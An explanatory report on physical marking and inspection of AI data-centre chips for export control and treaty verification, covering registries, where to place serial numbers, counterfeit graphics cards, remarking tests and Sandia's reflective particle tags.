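# Physical marking and inspection of AI chips: engraved numbers, glitter patterns and tamper-evident seals

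## Why anyone needs to tell one AI chip from another

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training or running artificial-intelligence models, such as Nvidia's H100 or its successors. Governments that want rules on AI development are interested in these chips because a rule about hardware is easier to check than a rule about software. Checking such a rule requires knowing which chip is which, where each one is and whether anyone has interfered with it. Physical marking and inspection is the low-technology way to find out. It means putting a number or a random pattern on the hardware, photographing it, sealing the hardware and sending a person to look. Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods for decades, but most of them are still only proposals for AI chips.

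The case for starting with chips is that inspectors can count them and very few firms can make them. A chip is an object that sits in one place at a time, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks in chip production: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging step that follows, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent.

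Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that a verifier should track chips from the factory onward and not rely on finding secret data centres. Tens of thousands of data centres exist, only a small fraction probably hold AI chips, and developers may increasingly spread one training run over several buildings. A lost chip is also hard to find because it looks like any other computer hardware from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a specific owning company. They attribute another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown holders.

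Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Epoch AI reached it in two ways, using indictments and press reports of diverted chips for one and the number and size of sellers on the Chinese grey market for the other. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; the model allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling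 of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, converted that to about 1.5 million chips if all were of the newer B200 type.

An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* called diversion "a drop in the bucket", at under half of one per cent in recent court cases, while Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The gap is smaller than it looks, because court cases include only what prosecutors have found. A reliable list of chips and where they are supposed to be would narrow it. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the think tank CNAS wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, and called this a primary problem.

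### From die to rack

People loosely use the word "chip" for a set of nested objects, some of which are much easier to separate than others.

| Part | What it is | What it takes to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Die | The piece of silicon that carries the circuits; some recent AI chips join two | Stripping away the package, mechanically or with chemicals |
| Package | The housing that holds the die and its stacks of memory | Heating the solder that holds it to the module |
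| Module | The circuit board on which the package sits, with its power components | Unfastening it from the server, a routine repair |
| Server | The machine that holds several modules, often eight, with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling | Disconnecting it and sliding it out |
| Rack | The cabinet that holds the servers; some makers now sell a whole rack as one system | Moving equipment and a loading dock |

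A mark identifies only the part it is on, not the parts inside. A serial number on a server's case is no evidence about the modules it contains, and a number on a module's heat sink is weak evidence about the die underneath. In the 2026 Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly moved stickers from genuine servers to dummies, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

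The die itself usually has an identifier already. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the electronic chip ID, a code that the factory burns into fuses on each die before packaging. It typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. This digital identifier is not visible to a camera. An inspector can read it without opening the package, but only through an electrical connection to test pins on the board.

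### Three questions, and what answers them

"Checking a chip" can mean any of three things:

- Which chip is this?
- Has anyone opened or altered it?
- Is it where its owner declared it to be?

Confirming a chip's identity, its location or that nobody has tampered with it does not confirm the other two. A chip with the right number may sit on a board that someone has modified, an untouched chip may be in the wrong country, and a chip in the right building may be a convincing fake.

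A mark, which arms-control texts call a tag, addresses the first question. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* defines a tag as any intrinsic characteristic or applied feature that identifies a particular item. The definition covers both accidental scratches and deliberately engraved numbers, and NTI notes that the simplest tag is a serial number or bar code. How much a mark proves depends on how hard it is to copy or move. A printed label on a server proves little if the owner wants to cheat and can print a copy.

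NTI defines a seal as a device that prevents undetected access. It doesn't have to keep anyone out, but it must leave a permanent and unambiguous record that someone got in. A seal can reveal only access that happens after it is applied, and only through the openings it spans. Hardware that was altered earlier can sit behind an intact seal. The seal also needs its own identifying mark, because otherwise an intruder could break it and fit a new one. A seal that ties a server to its rack also gives some evidence of the server's location, because nobody can remove the server without breaking the seal.

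Inspection is the main way to check where a chip is. An inspector who finds the chip in its declared place has established that it was there during the visit, but the owner could move it the next morning. Proposals for inspection therefore often add short notice, repeat visits or cameras. Marks and seals also depend on inspection, because someone has to read them, and a seal won't deter tampering if no one checks whether it is broken.

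None of this reveals what the chip has been computing. Scher and Thiergart treat that as a separate, harder problem to tackle once the verifier knows where the chips are.

### Registries and chains of custody

To check a chip's number, an inspector needs a registry that lists each chip's identifier, owner and declared location. CNAS proposed that BIS build one for exported AI chips and require owners to report each resale, loss or destruction. Officials would then inspect chips chosen at random from the registry, checking that their identities match and looking for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar registry for treaties, in which data-centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator. They judge it feasible in under a year.

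A registry built from owners' declarations can show that a declared chip has gone missing, but it cannot reveal chips that nobody declared, because it has no total to check the declarations against. Cankaya argues that this total almost certainly exists in TSMC's production records, and that TSMC should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them now. The fingerprint would not disclose any chip's identity, but if the records were later changed, they would no longer match it. Another advantage is that neither the United States nor China would have to take the other's word for how many chips exist.

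Chain of custody is the record that connects the factory to the data centre. NTI defines the term broadly as establishing where an item came from, tracking its movements between facilities, and confirming that no one has altered it on the way. Many companies can handle AI chips along this route. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers. A chip may legitimately make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer, and the monitoring group C4ADS found shipments from Taiwan to Vietnam for which testing offered a convenient explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are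 sold*.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through that network on paper is not feasible. They suggest tracing a random sample through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, but they expect this to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged. This weakness is a good argument for marking the chips as well, since only something on the hardware can tie the documents to the chips in the crate.

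### Who checks whom

In every case, one party (the owner) holds the chips and another (the verifier) checks them. Two versions of this relationship recur in the literature, and a mark that is adequate in one may be worthless in the other.

In the first case, an export regulator checks companies. The regulator has legal authority and can reach the chip designer, but it has too few staff. CNAS counted about 1,000 BIS end-use checks in 2021, for all controlled goods worldwide. The opponent is a business. In 2023 CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs did more of the Chinese smuggling than state-backed networks, and expected that to change as the chips grew more valuable. The schemes have grown, though many still depend on false paperwork. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that the shipper had declared as electric components. The Associated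 Press (2026) reported that officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Smugglers of this kind want a profit, so a check can be worth having even if a determined person could beat it. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

In the second relationship, rival states check each other under a treaty, and the checks must meet a much stricter standard. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude. Such an opponent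 can build replicas of the verifier's equipment and practise attacks on them in secret until one works reliably.

Unlike an open attacker, a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to hide its cheating. It must get past every layer of checking every time, so by this reasoning even imperfect checks are worth combining. Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as a helpful layer that nobody should rely on alone, and expects the hardware to need cameras, sensors or guards as well.

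The party being inspected may also distrust the inspectors. A company may worry that an export inspector will learn its trade secrets, but a state that admits a rival's inspectors has to assume that some of them are spies. Cankaya would have each side treat any processor it did not make itself as untrustworthy, even after inspecting it. Paint and seals look attractive in that setting because a mark without electronics cannot transmit anything, although the camera that reads it can.

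### Low technology, high technology and borrowed glitter

Scher and Thiergart sort the ways of locating chips into two approaches. In the low-technology approach, countries declare their chips, a registry lists them, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is present, with continuous camera surveillance where visits are too infrequent. Scher and Thiergart considered this technically feasible immediately but politically difficult, because it means letting foreigners into data centres. In the high-technology approach, each chip reports its own location and signs the report with a secret key it holds. This needs far less access but works only if nobody extracts the key. Their November 2024 estimate was that adequately secure versions were at least two years away, and those two years have now passed. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such location checks for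 exports within about a year, using features of existing chips, but they are considering evasion by smugglers, not by the most capable states.

Experience with nuclear inspections is encouraging for the low-technology approach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems that states have widely adopted. But an earlier system, designed around facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Marks and seals have the same limitation, because inspectors can apply them only to hardware that someone has presented for inspection.

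Writers on AI treaties have borrowed numbers and seals from this history fairly directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests unique identifiers for chips and cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material as the most significant precedent. A glitter marking is made by fixing reflective flakes in a clear coating, where they settle at random, and photographing the pattern, which even its maker could not easily repeat. NTI's reading list includes papers from 2009 and 2010 on a "reflective particle tag" for arms control, and Distrust's *Tamper Evidence Methods* explains how to cover laptop screws with layers of different glitters and photograph the result. No published proposal appears to apply glitter, or any similar optical pattern, to AI chips by name. The closest method is electronic. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location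 Verification*, Tee and Happel identify individual processors by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys, with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

Glitter patterns are therefore a borrowed idea that nobody has publicly tested on AI chips, and seals are only a little further along. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators as a project still to be done. It suggests surveying existing seals, locks and camera systems, and estimates that adapting what other fields already use would take two to ten person-years.

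## Choosing where the mark goes, and engraving or printing a number

Every choice of where to mark an AI chip involves a tradeoff, because the parts an inspector can see most easily are also the easiest to separate from the silicon that does the computing.

| Part marked | What the mark identifies | What someone can exchange without disturbing it | What an inspector must do to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
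| Die | The processor silicon | The memory stacks, the board and the server | Remove the heat sink or cold plate and clean the die |
| Package | The housing around the die and memory | The memory stacks and, with more difficulty, the die | Usually remove the heat sink or cold plate |
| Module | The circuit board, or whichever part of it has the label | The whole package | Open the server and sometimes lift a cover |
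| Server | The case | Every module inside | Walk up to the rack |

A heat sink is a block of metal fins that carries heat from the chip into the air. A cold plate does the same with liquid running through it. Either one presses against the top of the package and hides anything engraved there. On gaming graphics cards, for example, Nvidia puts the model designation on the die. Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* points out that checking it means removing the whole cooling assembly and cleaning the chip.

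Reaching a module also takes work. According to Dell's service instructions, getting to an H100 in an eight-GPU server requires a technician to take out the fan cage, loosen ten screws, pull out the tray of GPUs, slide off its cover and lift a plastic cover from the module's heat sink. Liquid cooling adds steps. Lenovo's *Remove the GPU* describes the procedure for one liquid-cooled server, which involves taking out the tray, removing its cover and braces, disconnecting the cables and undoing 20 screws, 14 of them in the water loop. The machine has to be off, and most owners would probably insist that their own staff do the work.

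A server's number can be on the outside. NVIDIA's *Inventory Pull-out Tab* shows an Nvidia network switch with its serial number on a tab that slides out of the rear panel. An inspector could read hundreds of such tabs in an afternoon without opening any equipment.

### Repairs change what is inside a server

Operators sometimes replace a server's modules. Avellar and Grunewald cite a physical replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a fleet of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. That rate is based on six replacements reported in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). Operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips would not start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. That is about 0.36 per cent a year for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the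 H100s, though two H100 replacements are too few to show that the newer chip is less durable. With only six replacements in all, the true rate for the fleet could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 per cent a year.

Commercial data centres may replace more GPUs than the university system Cui and colleagues studied, where the H100s were still in early deployment and average utilisation was about 20 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. IBM was counting hardware failures in general, not replaced GPUs, so the figures aren't comparable, but they are a reason not to apply 0.45 per cent to every fleet.

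Even the low figure rules out using a server's number to identify the modules inside it. At 0.45 per cent a year, an eight-module server has about a 3.5 per cent chance of receiving a new module within a year, and about a one in six chance within five years. A data centre with 100,000 chips would make roughly 450 replacements a year. All of these could be legitimate repairs, and none would change the number on a server's case. An owner who had sold some modules abroad could claim that the unfamiliar ones in their place came from repairs.

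With a mark on each module, the registry can record which module left and which arrived, with only modest paperwork at this scale. The weakness is that a failed module still has a valid number. Unless someone confirms that it went back to the manufacturer or to a scrapyard, the owner can keep it and later present it in place of a working one. Avellar and Grunewald draw a more encouraging conclusion from the same figure. They argue that because data centres already have routines for swapping modules, an order to send in a particular one for checking would not be much of a burden.

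### Packages come apart too

Marking the package would tie the number more closely to the processor and its memory, if the two stay together. In November 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that smugglers were separating memory from processors. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* summarises the account of one smuggler, who owns a chip-design firm that makes cheap, slow processors and has them packaged with high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away.

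The reported method of soldering fast memory onto useless processors depends on how the export rules treat combined packages. BIS's December 2024 rules require a licence to send the fastest memory to China on its own. Regulators judge a package that combines memory and a processor by its processing performance, so fast memory can pass the controls if it is packaged with a slow processor. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that the exclusion applies only where processing is the package's "dominant function", which would be hard to argue for these packages.

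Heating often ruins the memory, but each surviving stack sells for about $4,000. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks, worth $24,000 to $32,000 together, so workshops can afford a high failure rate. When IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* covered the story, no agency had confirmed it. The processors involved were also throwaway parts, not registered AI chips. The Russian-language article *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) reports that brokers also sell chips taken out of old Nvidia accelerators, which is a closer parallel.

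If an owner removed the memory from a registered chip, the mark on the package or die would stay with the processor. An inspector who read only the number would count that chip as present. Switching it on would reveal the missing memory, because the processor cannot run AI models without it. Separate numbers on the memory stacks would also help in principle, but the cooler would cover them too.

The module is probably the best single place for a mark, because technicians handle it as a unit and Nvidia already numbers it. Its main weakness is that a competent workshop can desolder the package and mount another on the same board. A registry can partly compensate by listing the server's number, the module's number and the number fused into the die in one record, so that swapping any of the three parts produces a mismatch.

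Where the mark can go also depends on when it is added. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and new dies or packages could be marked during manufacture, before anyone fits a cooler. But millions of chips are already in use, and engraving their dies would mean dismantling the cooling on working machines. For these chips, inspectors would in practice have to mark the module or the server.

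### Stickers, lasers and square codes

A sticker is the cheapest way to number hardware, and a factory or an inspector can apply one in seconds without changing the product. Some labels tear or leave a residue when peeled, which makes removal easier to notice, but a forger with a label printer can make a new label without removing the original.

A laser marker burns away or discolours a thin layer of the surface. The mark cannot peel off, and it withstands heat and cleaning better than ink, but someone can still grind down the surface and engrave a different one. A bare die has little material to spare for engraving, because deep engraving could crack the silicon and the top face has to conduct heat into the cooler.

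Either method can produce a two-dimensional code, such as a QR code, which is a square grid of light and dark cells that a camera reads. Electronics manufacturers also use Data Matrix codes, which fit a long number into a few millimetres. Both types contain redundant data, so a scanner can recover the number even if scratches have destroyed part of the grid. The codes are useful in cramped, dimly lit racks, and they save inspectors from copying long numbers by hand. They add no security, because a copied grid scans the same as the original.

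Industry standards describe how to track such numbers. IPC-1782 sets graded levels of traceability for electronic products and their components, and SEMI T23 covers tracing single semiconductor devices through the supply chain. Neither is specific to AI chips. Following them would help make a registry's records compatible with manufacturers' records, but it would not make a number hard to copy.

NVIDIA's short guide *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023) is the clearest public description of where to find the serial number for AI chips in use today. On cards such as the H100 and A100, the number is on a sticker with a bar code, normally on the rear plate near the bracket that holds the card in its slot. The position may vary, but NVIDIA says every GPU has a visible label. The owner can also read the number in software, through the operating system or the small management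 computer built into many servers. The guide predates NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and does not cover marks on the die or package.

Some other components are marked more thoroughly. NVIDIA's *Jetson Xavier NX Series Product Marking Specification*, which covers a small computing module rather than a data-centre chip, calls for a label with a part number, serial number, bar code and country of origin. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor's *AOH011V12AM2 Marking Description* shows a power module with a date code, an individual serial number and a QR code on the package itself. Numbering each package is therefore already a commercial practice for at least some parts, so AI chip makers would not have to invent it.

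### Why a number cannot prove that the chip is genuine

A printed or engraved number is enough to identify a chip if nobody is trying to cheat. Authentication is harder, because the inspector has to establish that the chip is the registered one even if someone is lying. The inspector can't establish this from the number, because anyone who can read it can copy it onto something else.

A registry will catch a forger who invents a number that isn't on the list, and long random numbers are harder to guess than sequential ones. A manufacturer could also add a digital signature to the code to prove that it issued the number. But a forger who copies the whole code copies the signature too, and the copy passes all these checks because nothing ties the signature to the metal or silicon it is marked on.

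Inspectors can catch a copier mainly by finding the same number on chips in two data centres, since at least one of those chips must be false. They have to see both, though, so an owner who has shipped the original to a country that admits no inspectors runs little risk of being caught. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could similarly transfer a chip's identifier to a different chip or submit a replica with the right number. Preventing this requires something on the hardware that is hard to reproduce, which is why random patterns are of interest.

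### Remarked graphics cards

The best-documented recent forgeries come from the second-hand market in gaming graphics cards. Manufacturers mark these cards in similar ways to data-centre chips, and the fakes show what a forger working for profit can do.

In April 2026 Northwest Repair, an American repair business, published a video about a non-working Asus RTX 4090 that a customer had bought on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports that someone had ground the original markings off the processor and memory chips and laser-engraved new ones. The new logos and part numbers were correct, including the processor's designation, AD102-300-A1. The board had no leftover flux or scorching to suggest that anyone had reworked it. The compound around the processor looked rather dark, but the technician at first attributed this to overclocking by an earlier owner.

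Inspection under a microscope exposed the fake. One solder pad looked different from its neighbours, the board had faint streaks that may have come from ultrasonic cleaning, and someone had visibly shaved the tops of the memory chips. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* also mentions a spot of glue and some missing components. The most telling clue was the arrangement of tiny capacitors around the processor, which matched Nvidia's older RTX 3000 generation. The technician thought only a factory could have done the work. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article disagreed, arguing that it takes little skill to fit chips that don't have to work.

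Other forgers have been less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* describes a 2025 case in which three of four supposed RTX 4090s sent to another technician contained older processors with altered engravings. Two of the fakes had a QR code in the wrong place. A genuine 4090 has the code in the extreme bottom-left corner of the base that holds the die, while the older cards have it slightly higher. ITC.ua's *The next level of scam* explains that forgers don't usually move the code. The third fake had an unusually thin green base. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, from June 2026, describes a card whose processor was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030.

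The better fakes had the right engraved text, and technicians recognised them by details the forger had not changed. This is encouraging for inspectors who know what a genuine chip looks like. But the sample is a poor guide to how often forgery succeeds, because these cards reached a repair bench after they were found dead, and a remarked card that worked might never get the same attention.

The clues would also be much less useful to a chip registry. The graphics-card forgers were passing off one model as another, so the capacitors, the base and the position of the code could all fail to match the label. An owner trying to deceive a registry might take a broken H100 and give it the serial number of a working H100 that has left the country. Because the broken chip really is an H100, the only visible evidence would be traces of the relabelling, and there might be none if the number is on a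 sticker.

### Testing for a changed mark

Buyers of electronic components have long had to deal with remarked parts, and SAE International publishes test methods for detecting them, called AS6171. Testers usually begin with a microscope, looking for sanding marks, uneven texture or lettering that differs from a genuine sample. Forgers often hide sanding under a fresh coating, so testers may also wipe the surface with a solvent that can dissolve the coating or lift ink that should be permanent. X-ray images can show whether the inside matches a known genuine part. A laboratory can also test the part electrically, or open the package and read the manufacturer's markings on the die.

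The microscope and solvent tests are quick and need only modest equipment, but the tester needs an exposed surface, a genuine sample and enough experience to notice small differences. For an AI chip, exposing the surface means switching off the server and removing the cooler. Solvent tests reveal coatings and ink, so they may not detect a number engraved directly into a clean surface. X-ray inspection compares designs, so it is little help in telling apart two chips of the same model.

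Opening the package gives stronger evidence but destroys the chip. A company can check a batch of 10,000 cheap components by destroying five, because a dishonest seller has probably remarked the whole batch. But an owner of 10,000 AI chips might have forged only 50 of the numbers, and five chips chosen at random would include a forgery only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Each chip destroyed would also cost tens of thousands of dollars. There appears to be no published trial of these tests on AI chips.

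Comparing the number on the label with the one the chip reports electronically is more practical. This leaves the hardware intact and catches a forger who has changed only the sticker. But the reading passes through the owner's computer, so it can be manipulated too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by their visible serial numbers first, then asking a powered-on chip for attestation, in which it signs a reply with its secret key. They describe this as stronger than checking serial numbers alone, but slower and more expensive.

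### What a plain number can still do

The random sampling in Scher and Thiergart's low-technology scheme would be difficult without numbers, because the chips all look alike. If the modules are numbered, an inspector can choose 50 out of 10,000 from a list before arriving and ask to see those 50. Otherwise, the owner could show the inspector 50 modules in one hall, then move them to the next hall and show them again.

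Labels are also useful for sorting. A customs officer who opens a crate of servers can compare the labels with the registry and separate equipment that belongs on that route from equipment registered to somebody else. The same lookup can reveal a module that its owner has reported as scrapped, or one that should be in another country. A bar code sticker is adequate for this routine work and costs almost nothing.

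Many diverters may not bother to change the numbers. A serial number on a seized module, or in a photograph a reseller posted online, can lead investigators to the first buyer and from there to the company that passed the module on. Changing the labels on several thousand modules takes time and equipment, and involves more people who might talk. Some smugglers will still do it, as the alleged transfer of stickers to dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering on the labels and to check that the equipment works.

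## Making a random pattern that is hard to copy

An engraved number is easy to copy repeatedly, while a random glitter pattern is easy to make but hard to copy. A technician can make one in a few minutes by stirring flakes into clear lacquer and dabbing the mixture onto a circuit board. To copy it, a forger has to measure the position and tilt of each flake and build a replica flake by flake. Each chip has a different pattern, so the forger has to repeat this work for every chip.

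Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, lists four rules about copying that Don Bauder drew up at Sandia National Laboratories, the US nuclear weapons laboratory where this work began. People with the same technology can copy anything made to a specified design, as counterfeiters in Hong Kong had done with credit card holograms. People can also copy any surface feature, down to some limit of detail, and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. The hardest thing to copy is a randomly produced pattern in more than two dimensions.

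Randomness alone is not enough, because a forger can photograph and print a random scatter of flat dots. The pattern also needs depth and flakes tilted at different angles. A tilted flake flashes only when light reaches it from the right direction, so moving the lamp makes some flakes go dark and others light up, an effect that a printed photograph does not reproduce.

### Sandia's reflective particle tags

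Sandia developed its tags to count missiles. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty that would limit certain missiles without banning them, so an inspector who found a missile would need to know whether it was one of the permitted ones. In 1989 the Americans demonstrated the tag to the Soviet delegation, and the US Defense Nuclear Agency hired the contractor BDM to help turn it into field equipment. BDM's report, *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), describes the work in detail.

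The tag was a patch of clear acrylic resin full of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron ore that breaks into irregular grains with flat faces. An inspector daubed the mixture onto the missile, hardened it with an ultraviolet lamp and added a clear top coat. The reader contained a small video camera and 20 lamps, and took 20 pictures, each lit by a different lamp. A computer then compared each picture with the one taken under the same lamp at enrolment, when the mark was first recorded.

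In November 1990 BDM had operational staff make tags on samples of missile material and read them on a workbench, in sunlight, indoors, in darkness and in the cold. From the scores, Hill and colleagues predicted that a wrong tag would pass as the right one in about two of every 100 million readings. Genuine tags failed too often, especially in extreme cold. After improvements to the reader and its software, the researchers chose a pass mark that they expected to reject one genuine tag in a million and accept a wrong one about three times in 10^22. That last rate is too low to confirm by experiment. It comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and it covers accidental confusion between two genuine tags, not forgery.

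Tests also exposed the tags to heat, cold, humidity, vibration, salt fog and fungus. Tags on composite materials such as Kevlar had no significant problems. On aluminium and steel, match scores fell by more than 15 points out of 100 in the salt fog and fungus tests, because the metal corroded around the tag.

START never used them. On 18 April 1991 the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered BDM to stop developing the system, on which the contractor spent about $1.7 million in all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had earlier favoured a fibre-optic loop, partly because it seemed less intrusive than attaching something to the missile. START, which the two countries signed that July, relied on a "unique identifier" for mobile missiles. The US Department of State's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines this as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies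 with its own technology. The negotiators settled for this number although a much stronger mark was nearly ready. Owners of AI chips might also find it intrusive for a foreign inspector to glue something to their hardware.

Sandia kept working on the idea. Its conference paper *Random patterns and biometrics for counterfeit deterrence* proposed particle tags for identity cards and passports, and in 2018 the laboratory applied for a patent on a system that reads reflective particle tags quickly and without contact.

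### Lasers and nail polish

Computer security researchers took up random patterns about a decade after the missile work. "Physical One-Way Functions" (Pappu et al., 2002) describes a token of clear epoxy containing tiny glass spheres. A laser beam scatters off the spheres and produces speckle, a grainy pattern of light and dark spots. The function is "one-way" because it is easy to read the speckle from the token but very hard to build a token that produces a given speckle. Such objects are now called physical unclonable functions, although "unclonable" is more a hope than a proven property.

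A laser lets the verifier test the same pattern in many different ways, which a single photograph does not. Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues (2023), in *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions*, describe an early design in which the position and polarisation of the beam act as a question and the speckle as the answer. The verifier can record thousands of questions and answers at enrolment and use each one only once, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying an earlier answer.

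Glitter nail polish and a phone are a much cheaper alternative to Sandia's equipment, but without its 20 lamps and precise alignment. *Random Mosaic* (2021), a guide by the privacy group dys2p, credits the idea of painting glitter polish over device screws to a talk that Eric Michaud and Ryan Lackey gave at a hacker congress in December 2013. In bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang ranks glitter and the random fibres in paper one level above an ordinary warranty sticker.

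### How many patterns there are

Imagine a patch of coating divided into 10,000 cells, 100 by 100, with 200 flakes in it and no more than one flake per cell. The number of possible arrangements is the number of ways to choose 200 cells out of 10,000:

10,000! / (200! × 9,800!) ≈ 2^1,409

That number has 425 digits, but the verifier can use only part of this variety because two readings of the same patch never agree perfectly. The made-up allowances below show how quickly the number shrinks.

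- **Position error.** If the camera may misplace a flake by one cell in any direction, the verifier can only tell which three-by-three block it is in. There are about 1,111 blocks, and about 2^750 ways to fill 200 of them.
- **Lost flakes.** Some flakes break off, disappear under dust or fail to catch the light. If the verifier passes any reading in which at least 150 of the 200 flakes match, an unrelated patch has about a 1 in 2^317 chance of passing.
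- **Uneven mixing.** If the brush always drags the flakes into the same half of the patch, unrelated patches look more alike, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2^156.

Even with the last figure, comparing every pair of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips (about 2^48 comparisons) would have less than a 1 in 2^100 chance of producing an accidental match.

Tests on real tags support this. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports a test on 4,932 images of 244 tags, each image lit from one of four directions. The team compared one image of each tag with the whole collection, making about 1.2 million comparisons. When the tag and the lighting were the same, an average of 45 per cent of the features matched. When either differed, the average was 0.02 per cent. The lowest score for a genuine match was 3.28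 per cent, from an out-of-focus image, and the highest for a false one was 0.46 per cent, so any pass mark between the two would have produced no errors.

A smaller Sandia trial tested whether repeated readings of the same tag match. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) read three tags 1,543 times, removing the camera between readings. The software failed to complete 14 per cent of the attempts, mostly because it could not read the printed label, but every completed reading matched.

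A chance match is therefore negligible, and a verifier should worry about deliberate copying instead. The owner of an AI chip keeps it in its own building for years and can photograph the mark under any light, so it doesn't have to guess the pattern. In the example, a copier has to place 200 flakes rather than search through 2^1,409 arrangements. The verifier's allowances make this easier, because only 150 of the flakes have to be right and each can be anywhere in its block.

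### What a copier has to reproduce

In *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) estimate how hard a tag is to copy using four factors: how many particles appear in the images, how precisely the reader locates each one, how precisely it measures the particle's tilt, and how much of the particle's outline it can detect. Sandia's standard reader, which clamps onto the tag, locates a particle to within 6.7 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a typical hair, and measures its tilt to within 1.7 degrees. A handheld version measured tilt less precisely, to within 6 degrees, but located particles to within 3.4 micrometres and detected about 12 times as many. Using a rough formula, Smartt and colleagues rated the handheld reader about three times as secure. They caution that there is no way to calculate security in absolute terms,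 because it depends partly on how hard an adversary would find it to replicate the tag.

These tolerances depend on how the tag is read as much as on the tag itself. If an inspector photographs a Sandia tag with a phone under a ceiling light, someone copying it no longer has to match the tilt to within 2 degrees, and may not have to match it at all.

Smaller particles are harder to handle and place, and more of them fit into the same area. But photographing them takes a sharper camera, which is a drawback in a dark, cramped rack. The hematite grains in different versions of Sandia's tags averaged between about 80 and 180 micrometres, while cosmetic glitter can be large enough to pick out by eye. Shape also matters, and Tolk explains that Sandia chose crushed hematite mainly because no two grains have the same outline. Aluminium-coated plastic flakes are more regular, but Tolk considers them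 good enough for less extreme threats.

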